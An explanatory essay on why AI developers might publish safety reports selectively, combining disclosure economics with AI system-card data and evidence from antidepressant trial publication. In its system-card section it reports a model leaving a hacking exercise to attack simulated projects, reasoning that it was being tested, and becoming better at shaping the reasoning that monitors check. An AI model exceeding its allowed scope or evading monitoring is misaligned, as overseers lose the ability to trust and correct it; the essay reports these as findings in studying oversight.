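# Selective disclosure of safety documentation by AI developers

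## What AI developers publish about safety, and what selective disclosure means

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often publish a safety report when they release a new model. They call it a system card or a model card, using the two terms loosely. It describes the model's properties, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it put in place. The practice grew out of custom and voluntary promises, but laws have recently added requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. Developers still largely decide which models get a card and what goes into it.

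That freedom makes selective disclosure possible, which means publishing some results or documents and withholding others depending on what they show. A developer that published cards for its well-behaved models and nothing about the troubling ones would be disclosing selectively, even if every sentence it published were true. Anyone who judged its models by the published cards would think them safer than they are.

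### What the documents contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent and very long example. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, the day it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The section on training data is a few sentences long and discloses little. Most of the card reports test results on how often Astra handles harmful requests safely, how well it withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), how many factual errors it makes, and whether it deceives users or breaks restrictions while it works. OpenAI compares most of these results with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

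The card also covers dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In one, Astra answered 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology and scored about 56%. OpenAI's warning line was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. On another test, about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the warning line of 54%. OpenAI ran four such tests for this level of biological risk. Counting refusals as correct, it found Astra above the line on three.

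Developers use safety frameworks to turn scores like these into decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it does when a model reaches one. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Other companies' frameworks are similar but not uniform. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, while NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies put more weight on risks in particular fields of use.

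In a risk assessment, the developer then judges how likely the model is to cause serious harm and whether the safeguards suffice, and explains why. For Astra, OpenAI's experts set the model to attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working exploit for a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. It also rated the model High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to speed up AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged them sufficient for launch. Both relied on an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI has published only a summary of that report because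 it says some of the detail would be useful to attackers.

Outside assessments are tests or audits by organisations outside the developer. Contributors to the Astra card included the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group Apollo Research, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the security company Irregular. Some of their findings were unflattering. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Apollo had three days for its tests and warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence, because Astra so often reasoned that it was being tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue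 for deeper audits that cover a whole company and give auditors secure access to non-public information. They note that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information.

### Where the practice came from

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019), in which Mitchell and colleagues proposed that "short documents" accompany trained models and show how performance varied across groups of people, for instance by race, sex or skin type. Their two examples were models that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the nine sections of their template, which run from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats. The proposal was not concerned with dangerous capabilities, and *EvalCards*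 (2025) points out that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. Developers kept the name but filled the document with new material, so the original template gives little guidance on what a card for a modern model should contain.

In July 2023 several leading companies, including Google and OpenAI, agreed to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). They promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and comparable models. In a comment published days later that month,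 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a system only as capable as GPT-4 fell outside the scope, and that narrower systems probably did too. Because the commitment covered only "public releases", it also excluded any model that a company used only internally.

A second group of companies signed commitments in September 2023 that used a different threshold. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) applied to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". A company well behind the leaders was therefore committed to reporting on each new model that surpassed its own previous best, which the July wording would not have required.

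The UK government published the third set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on 21 May 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the full text. Sixteen companies signed at first, and others followed. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This was wider than the American definition of July 2023, which did not cover models that only matched the most advanced ones.

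Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires a company to write a card for a cheaper model that is weaker than frontier models, so a missing card is not always a broken promise. Both texts also allow developers to withhold some safety information, and to withhold more of it the more dangerous a model is. The White House signatories had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that these were "responsible to publicly disclose". The Seoul signatories could withhold information that would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the public benefit, though they were still to share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

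### Three claims and the evidence each needs

People who accuse developers of hiding their riskiest systems may be making any of three claims, from weakest to strongest: that safety documents are missing, that they are missing more often for riskier systems, or that companies withhold them because of the risk. People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it proved the third.

Showing that documents are missing requires a list of models, a list of documents and a rule for matching them. The number of gaps depends on that rule. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as an appendix to the Astra card, and a week later it added another for a line of always-on agents called dots. Someone looking for a separate card under each name would record three gaps, even though OpenAI had published the results. The number also depends on when someone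 counts. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and published its safety results some weeks later. Someone counting on launch day would record a gap that someone counting after those results came out would not. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, some people argue that the White House commitments never required a card on the day of release.

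Testing the claim that documents are missing more often for riskier systems requires a measure of risk for models that have no card. Since the card is the usual source of this information, the measure has to come from elsewhere, such as outside tests, public capability rankings or incident records. Differences between developers can also distort the comparison. A small company may publish little about any of its models, and if those models also happen to be poorly safeguarded, missing documents will be associated with higher risk across the industry even if no developer withholds documents selectively. Comparing models from the same developer removes part of this problem.

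To show that a company withheld a document because of the risk, one needs to know what the company had found and why it didn't publish. Internal records or staff testimony would be the most direct evidence. Haste, cost and trade secrecy can also keep a document from being published, as can a failure to run any tests. Transformer observed that for weeks after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was unclear to outsiders whether Google had done any safety testing, though the company told Nolan and Kahn that it had. The phrase "because of the risk" is also ambiguous. OpenAI openly withholds parts of its Safeguards Report because the details might help an attacker, whereas the accusation is that a company withheld information to avoid embarrassment or delay. From outside, the two motives can look the same.

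### What "risk" means

The word "riskier" hides another ambiguity. A model may be risky because it is capable of great harm, because it tends to misbehave without anyone asking it to, because its safeguards are weak, or because a great many people use it. These need not go together. OpenAI's card for Astra, with the results from Irregular that it includes, shows how far they can come apart:

| Meaning of risk | Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
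|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking challenges solved in Irregular's tests | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Tendency to misbehave | Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Safeguards: refusals | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Safeguards: monitoring | Success at controlling its own written reasoning when told to (lower is safer) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Astra has more dangerous capabilities than GPT-5.6 Sol but behaves more safely. The evidence on its safeguards is mixed. It refuses far more of the hostile prompts, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. It is also much better at shaping the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble, and OpenAI acknowledged in its short *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor. The behavioural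 result also calls for some caution, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded such cases, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, but that check can only catch awareness that a model puts into words.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. OpenAI's most capable release therefore started with fewer users than it would have had in a general launch.

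Any claim that developers document their safer systems and neglect the riskier ones has to specify the kind of risk and use it consistently. Astra, which has a full card, is a risky model if a researcher ranks models by capability, so its card counts against the claim. But it is comparatively safe when models are ranked by misbehaviour, and the claim predicts that such a model would have a full card. OpenAI also published a card for GPT-5.6, so this pair shows no selection under either ranking.

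### Why the full count matters

The full count is the number of models, tests or audits that exist, whether published or not. Without it, nobody can calculate what share of the results is unpublished, and the published results can be badly misleading.

Suppose a developer publishes ten tests, and one of them shows a serious failure. The published failure rate is 10%. If the developer actually ran twenty tests, the true rate is between 5%, if all ten unpublished tests went well, and 55%, if they all went badly. In general, with *k* failures among *n* published tests and *N* tests in total, the true rate is between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The two bounds are equal when every test is published. When *N* is unknown, the published results rule out almost nothing. Readers who take the published 10% as typical are assuming that the choice of what to publish was unrelated to the results,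 which is the point in dispute.

Outsiders can easily list the models that a company sells, but it is harder to list the models it uses only internally or the tests it has run. In the Astra card, OpenAI named several tests that it had retired, gave reasons, and noted that it had left GPT-6 Luna out of one set of evaluations. Readers can take those omissions into account, but they can't do the same for a test that a company ran and never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings.

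The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on evaluations of more than 30 models, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Public figures for how many models an institute has tested are rare. But AISI presented the results in aggregate to show trends, so the report does not reveal whether the models that did worst were also the ones whose developers had published least.

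## Why a developer might publish for safe systems and stay silent about risky ones

Economists studied selective disclosure decades before the first system card. In two models from 1981, sellers who cannot lie end up revealing everything if buyers think carefully. Much of the later theory concerns why this often doesn't happen.

### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. Buyers can conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" on it and charged more. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least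 seven". A vague label therefore gains the seller nothing over printing the true number.

The same reasoning applies to safety results. Suppose that any safety score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that every developer knows its own model's score and wants outsiders to think it is high. Outsiders can check a published score, and they assume a silent developer's score is the average for all silent developers. If nobody published, that average would be 50, and every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The remaining silent developers would average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. That would cut the average to 12.5, and the process would repeat, pushing the average toward zero.

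The process stops only when no developer wants to change its choice. At that point a developer exactly at the cut-off score *T* does equally well either way. Publishing earns it *T*, and silence earns it the average of all scores below *T*, which is *T*/2:

*T* = *T*/2, so *T* = 0.

Everyone except a developer with the worst possible score publishes. Economists call this unraveling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to show a customer. The customer assumes that anything missing is bad, so the salesman shows everything. Milgrom pointed out that this requires the customer to be able to tell when something is missing. He also found that if the customer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones.

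Publishing only the best results can greatly distort a report. If a developer ran 20 independent tests, each equally likely to produce any score from 0 to 100, and published the best ten, the published scores would average about 74, while all 20 would average about 50. A reader who knew that 20 tests were run could correct for this by assuming that the other ten scored no higher than the worst one published.

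A report that includes a few bad results may still be incomplete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models hedge funds that show investors only the most recent part of their trading record. Investors are suspicious of very short records, so some funds in the model leave in early losses that they could have removed.

### When publishing costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a paper of 1983, studied what happens when disclosure is costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides from Stanford, gives the condition for the cut-off: the score there, minus the cost, must equal the average score of the silent. If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points,

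*T* − 10 = *T*/2, so *T* = 20.

A developer with a score of 20 gets 10 from publishing, after subtracting the cost, and 10 from staying silent. Developers that score below 20 stay silent, and the published scores average 60. Outsiders can work out that a silent developer scored below 20, but not whether it scored 2 or 19.

The cost of publishing a safety report may have nothing to do with safety, such as the cost of staff time. Whether a developer publishes still depends on its safety score, because only developers with good enough scores find the expense worthwhile. A company could truthfully say that it skipped a report to save money, and its disclosure would still be selective.

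The example also assumes that the developer fully values a reputation for safety. Its customers may care more about price and what the system can do, especially if the people at risk are strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. If each point of perceived safety is worth only *w* points to the developer, the condition becomes *w*(*T* − *T*/2) = 10, so *T* = 20/*w*. The cut-off rises to 40 when *w* is one half and to 100 when *w* is one fifth, at which point nobody publishes.

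Developers withhold more results if publishing costs more for riskier models. If the cost falls steadily from 20 points for a model that scores 0 to nothing for a model that scores 100, it still averages 10 across all models. But the cut-off *T* now satisfies *T* − 0.2(100 − *T*) = *T*/2, so it rises from 20 to about 28.6.

Jovanovic's model counts against compulsory disclosure, because in it companies already disclose more than is good for society, and the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. The example with a fixed cost shows how disclosure can be wasteful, since four fifths of developers give up 10 points each to publish, yet the average opinion of all AI models stays at 50. Jovanovic warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. Safety reports also have readers who never buy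 the product, such as regulators and the people who defend computer networks, who may be able to use what they learn to prevent harm.

### When outsiders do not know whether a test took place

In 1985 Ronald Dye proposed a different reason for silence. Some sellers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none, so sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

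Suppose that publishing is free but only half of developers hold test results. Out of every 100 developers, 50 have no results, and their models score 50 on average. Of the other 50, those below the cut-off hide their results. There are *T*/2 of them, and they average *T*/2. Outsiders credit every silent developer with the average of the combined group, which must equal *T*:

*T* = (50 × 50 + *T*/2 × *T*/2) / (50 + *T*/2)

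*T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0

*T* = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

About 29 of the 100 developers publish, 21 hide their results and 50 have nothing to publish. The published scores average 70.7, while the true average for all models is 50.

If a share *q* of developers hold results, the same steps give *T* = 100√(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). With 90% holding results, the cut-off falls to about 24, because silence has become harder to explain innocently. The true average is 50 in every row of this table:

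| Situation | Cut-off | Share of developers publishing | Average published score | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to publish, all hold results | 0 | 100% | 50 | none are silent |
| Publishing costs 10, all hold results | 20 | 80% | 60 | 100% |
| Free to publish, half hold results | 41.4 | 29% | 70.7 | 29% |
| Free to publish, 90% hold results | 24.0 | 68% | 62.0 | 68% |

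In Dye's model, careful readers are right about silent developers on average, but they overrate those hiding results and underrate those that have none. When half of developers hold results, readers estimate every silent developer's model at 41.4. The models with hidden results average about 21, and the untested ones average 50. Real readers may be less suspicious than this, which experiments would need to test.

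Smith suggests that costs are the more likely explanation where managers clearly have the information, and that Dye's model fits better where outsiders can't be sure they do. Both situations occur in AI. OpenAI's framework commits it to testing its leading models for certain dangers, so outsiders can assume that results exist. A small company that releases a model without comment may not have run any tests.

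In Dye's model, developers hide results that are worse than outsiders expected, even if the results are good in absolute terms, and publish poor results that beat expectations. Smith shows that shifting all scores by the same amount leaves the probability of disclosure unchanged. If everyone knew that one class of AI models scored 20 points lower than the rest, outsiders would expect 20 points less from its silent developers, the cut-off for disclosure would drop by 20, and the same share would hide their results. Dye's model therefore gives no reason to expect more missing documents for AI models that the public already knows are risky.

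### Choosing not to test

A developer can also avoid having bad results by not testing for them. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found that a duty to disclose can discourage testing.

In the example where half of developers hold results, outsiders credit a developer that publishes nothing with 41.4. A developer that tests can publish a score above 41.4 and stay silent about a lower one, so it can expect 58.6 on average. The test is worth 17.2 points to the developer, which will run it if it costs less than that. Now suppose a law requires developers to publish any results they hold. Outsiders then know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and they credit its model with 50. A developer that tests must publish its score, so it can also expect 50 on average. The test has lost all its commercial value, half because the developer can no longer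 hide a bad score and half because outsiders no longer suspect untested developers of hiding one.

This simple example overstates the effect. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model can adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing keeps some value under compulsory disclosure, though always less than under voluntary disclosure. Either rule may be better for society. Compulsory disclosure shows buyers every existing result, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests, some of which bring good news that nobody would otherwise have had. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

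A law that required developers to run the tests as well as publish the results would remove the problem, but regulators would have to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how narrow such rules tend to be. American bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for poisonous smoke. A list of required AI tests would probably have similar gaps, and developers would know best where they were.

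AI developers also test for reasons that do not depend on publication, such as finding faults before customers do. A disclosure law is therefore most likely to discourage optional tests, which check for problems nobody has asked about yet.

### Why some bad news comes out anyway

Companies often announce bad news, although the models of Verrecchia and Dye both imply a sharp cut-off below which nobody discloses. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains this by letting the cost of disclosure vary between companies in ways that outsiders can't see. The older models become special cases. If the cost is zero for everyone, disclosure unravels. If everyone faces the same, large enough cost, the result is Verrecchia's. Dye's model corresponds to a cost that is zero for companies with information and infinite for companies without it, since they have nothing to disclose.

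Suppose that half of the developers lose nothing by publishing and the other half lose 20 points, so that the average loss is again 10. Let *S* be the score that outsiders assume for a silent developer. The first group hides scores below *S*, and the second hides scores below *S* + 20. Setting *S* equal to the average score of all silent developers gives *S*² = 200, so *S* is about 14.1. The cutoffs are about 14.1 and 34.1, so a developer with a score of 15 may publish while another with a score of 34 stays silent.

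Bertomeu and colleagues tested the theory on companies' forecasts of their own annual earnings, using 19,060 observations, each covering one company in one year. The forecasts were on average somewhat better than analysts had expected, but a great many were worse. They estimated that companies published a forecast about 38% of the time when earnings came in one standard deviation above analysts' expectations, and about 30% of the time when earnings came in one standard deviation below. Companies favoured good news, but too slightly for anyone to detect it from a handful of cases. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes one embarrassing result may still withhold others. The estimates assume that a company's cost of disclosure is unrelated to its news, which may be untrue of AI developers.

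The paper also shows that a cost of disclosure doesn't always prevent unraveling, contrary to a common belief. If extremely bad outcomes are common enough, outsiders value silent companies so low that even those with bad news pay to disclose it. If customers and governments came to think that a silent AI developer might be hiding a catastrophic flaw, the developer could lose more by staying silent than by disclosing what it knows.

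### Reasons for AI developers to stay silent

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a developer might hesitate to report safety information to governments and other developers. Reports could give away trade secrets, damage the company's reputation, expose it to lawsuits, or put it at a disadvantage if its rivals do not report. Malicious people could also misuse the contents. Each of these reasons would lead to different gaps in what developers disclose. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the list comes partly from inside the industry, but it does not establish why any company withheld a particular document. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that AI providers generally have an incentive to reveal favourable information and hide the rest.

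A developer that fears liability has the most reason to stay silent when its test results are worst. If a company finds a serious flaw and releases the model anyway, its test report is evidence that it knew about the flaw. Employers who audit their hiring software for bias have a similar worry. The legally safest course may be to write a vague report or not to test at all. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

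Liability can have the opposite effect if the law punishes concealment. Marinovic and Varas (2016) found in *No news is good news* that when companies risk lawsuits for withholding bad news, they disclose less good news. Silence then suggests that nothing is wrong, so a company with good results has less need to announce them. Under such a law, AI developers would publish safety documents for their risky models but might not for their safe ones.

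The effect of disclosure rules also depends on liability rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because buyers know they will be compensated and don't need the information. That reasoning is much less convincing when the harm is too large for the firm to pay for.

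Competition over launch dates would lead developers to publish late or thin reports on flagship models, whether or not the results are bad. Testing and writing take time, and a week's delay hurts a developer most when a rival is about to release something similar. If haste was the reason, the full report should appear soon after the launch, so haste is a weak explanation when the report never appears.

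Kolt and colleagues also note that developers may be reluctant to report without assurance that their competitors will too. That reluctance would make companies, or the whole industry, publish less overall, but it would not explain why one company documented its safer models and neglected the others.

How much trade secrecy limits disclosure depends on what rivals could do with the information. Smith distinguishes news that discourages competitors from news that encourages them. Proof that a company is far ahead in a proprietary technology may persuade others to give up, so the company is happy to publish it. Evidence of strong demand for a product that anyone could make attracts competition, so companies tend to keep it to themselves. For AI, this predicts gaps in what developers publish about training data, methods and computing power, especially for models that use new techniques. Trade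 secrecy is a much weaker explanation for missing results on how often a model refuses harmful requests, because rivals would learn very little from them.

If developers withhold material because attackers could use it, they will withhold the most about their most dangerous models, even if their intentions are entirely good. But the missing material should be details, such as a working method for getting past a safeguard. A developer can usually say that a model reached a danger threshold without explaining how to exploit it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. If a company withholds the conclusion as well as the details, concern about attackers is a less likely reason.

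### Reasons to publish about a risky model

A high score on a hacking test is evidence of both danger and ability, so it worries a regulator but may impress an investor or a security company that wants to use the model for defence. Unraveling depends on readers agreeing about which results are bad. If they disagree, readers who see no hacking score can't tell whether the developer is hiding a dangerous model or a weak one. In *Private disclosure*, de Meza (1984) found that a truthful monopolist reveals everything of social value when disclosure is free and customers are all alike, but may reveal too little when customers' preferences conflict.

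If developers publish safety results to help sell their models, they will publish impressive results on dangerous capabilities and say less about misbehaviour and weak safeguards. They would often leave less capable models undocumented because the results would not impress anyone. A researcher who ranked models by capability would then find that the riskiest were the best documented, while one who ranked them by misbehaviour might find that the riskiest were the least documented.

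Reputation gives a developer a reason to publish even clearly bad news. Smith notes that managers may disclose it to become known as forthcoming. That reputation helps later, when outsiders believe the company's good news or give the company the benefit of the doubt. It should therefore be most useful to companies that expect to release many more models and sell to cautious customers, such as banks and governments. A company that is unknown or close to failure has less to gain. If reputation is the main motive, disclosure should vary more between companies than between one company's models. A company that always published and then skipped a model would attract suspicion, because outsiders would know it could have written a report.

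Staff can make it riskier for a company to stay silent. The people who run safety tests know the results, and some may resign, complain publicly or talk to journalists if the company withholds a serious finding. A company that expects a leak may prefer to publish first, with its own explanation. If so, disclosure should be more common at companies with large safety teams and for results that many employees have seen. Staff pressure does little to stop a company from deciding not to run a test, since there would be no result to leak. Outsiders would find it hard to measure this pressure, because when staff persuade a company to publish, it looks like ordinary disclosure.

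Safety frameworks affect publication differently, by changing what outsiders know about testing. Many require more tests as a model becomes more capable, so outsiders can be fairly confident that the developer of a leading model has results. In the worked example, raising the share of developers with results from 50% to 90% lowers the cut-off for publishing from 41.4 to 24.0, so developers publish more of their bad results. Publication should therefore be fuller for the most capable models, and more reports should be missing for smaller models that fall below the frameworks' thresholds. Silence about a leading model is also stronger evidence that its developer is hiding bad results. In the example, the same increase in testing raises the share of silent developers who are hiding results from 29% to 68%.

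## Tests in the laboratory and in other industries

Researchers can measure selective disclosure only if they know what people withheld. In a laboratory they know because they hand out the information themselves. Elsewhere they need an independent record, such as a drug regulator's files.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The unraveling argument assumes that people who see no result suspect a bad one. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender had private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders seem to have understood this. Their beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how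 much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs.

Even a few trusting readers can stop unraveling. In the earlier example with free publishing and results for every developer, the cut-off fell to zero because all readers reasoned correctly. Now suppose that a share *c* of readers assume that a silent developer's model is average and credit it with 50, while the rest still reason correctly. The condition for the cut-off *T* becomes:

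*T* = 50*c* + (1 − *c*) × *T*/2, so *T* = 100*c*/(1 + *c*)

If half of readers are this trusting, the third of developers that score below about 33 stay silent. Readers on average credit these developers' models with 33 points, twice their true average of about 17. If only one reader in ten is trusting, developers that score below about 9 still stay silent.

Receivers can correct their mistake if they repeatedly learn what silent senders withheld. Readers of AI safety documents rarely have that chance, because they learn what a developer withheld only if someone leaks it, an outsider repeats the test or something goes wrong. Regulators and large customers may do better than the receivers in the game, since they can ask a silent developer for its results and draw conclusions from a refusal.

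### What buyers do with partial information

Erlei and colleagues studied how people choose among AI systems when they know little about them. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, were right 15% of the time. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents, and participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right.

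Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. A smaller group, which always had nine lemons, also saw a score for data quality that identified every lemon.

The accuracy score on its own works much like selective disclosure, because a lemon with a high score looks good when its data quality is hidden. The score is more misleading when the market has more lemons. A participant who rejected every low-scoring system would be left with one lemon among eight systems if the market began with three lemons, but three among four if it began with nine.

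The table converts the participants' extra earnings, compared with those of people who saw only names, into correct answers:

| Lemons among the ten systems | What participants saw | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 3.0 |

Accuracy scores did not change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems when they used it. Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time. Feedback after every decision was therefore not enough for them to learn what kind of market they were in, perhaps because they faced a new set of systems each time.

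Complete information about AI systems doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. Even the participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions, and they earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

The experiment does not show whether AI developers hide bad results, because the researchers decided what participants saw. It also does not show whether customers penalize developers for withholding results, since no participant could compare a system with a score to one without. The lemons immediately harmed only the people who chose them, whereas a safety flaw may harm strangers months later. Erlei and colleagues add that safety is harder to quantify than accuracy, so users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure.

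### Antidepressant trials

Medicine offers much better evidence on what organisations choose to publish. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, say in advance how it will analyse the data, and later submit the results. The FDA's files therefore include all of these trials.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared those files with the journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They classed a trial as questionable if, for example, it missed its main goal but met several secondary ones.

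| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

About 3% of the positive trials were unpublished, compared with 61% of the others. A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, but 51% of all 74 trials were positive. The drugs also looked more effective than they were, with an average advantage over a placebo of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Trial size doesn't explain the gap, since published and unpublished trials had similar numbers of patients.

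The formula given earlier for the range of possible failure rates gives the wrong range here because it assumes that published results are accurate. With three reported failures among 51 published trials, and 74 trials in all, it gives a range of 4% to 35% for the share of trials that were not positive, but the true share was 49%. Eleven of the articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Nine of them left out the disappointing result on the trial's main measure, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result on another measure. Someone who only counted missing articles would have overlooked all 11. An AI developer could similarly publish a system card for every model and still leave out the tests that it had originally considered most important.

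Turner and colleagues found strong evidence that bad results went missing more often, but they could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish system cards themselves, so rejection by a journal can't explain a missing one.

The pattern was less clear for antipsychotic drugs. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* compared FDA files with journals for 24 trials, four of them unpublished. Three of the unpublished trials failed to show that the drug was better than a placebo, and the fourth found it worse than a competing drug. Even so, the link between a trial's outcome and its publication was not statistically significant. Anyone who compares a handful of models from one AI developer will face the same difficulty, because a real pattern in so few cases can look like chance.

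### What trial registration changed

A public register lists clinical trials before anyone knows their results, so that outsiders can notice when a result fails to appear. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2005, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of results.

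Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison with 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 others, or 47%. For the older drugs, the equivalent figure was 8% in the first study and 11% in the follow-up, which used a slightly different count. Of the remaining eight trials, six were unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article that highlighted a positive result. The journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' advantage over a placebo, but by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

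The follow-up lists the public register number of each trial that had one. All 22 trials with a number were published in a journal, two of them only in the combined article. Eight trials had no number, and six of those were unpublished. This fits the idea that registration makes results harder to hide, but the sample is small, and the trials without numbers may simply have been older.

Five of the six unpublished trials were negative trials of vilazodone. Journals published only that drug's two positive trials. For the two newest drugs, journals accurately reported all 14 trials, including five negative ones. An average for the whole industry would have hidden this difference between drugs, and an average for all AI developers could hide differences between developers. Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and public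 attention to antidepressants might have brought much of it about anyway.

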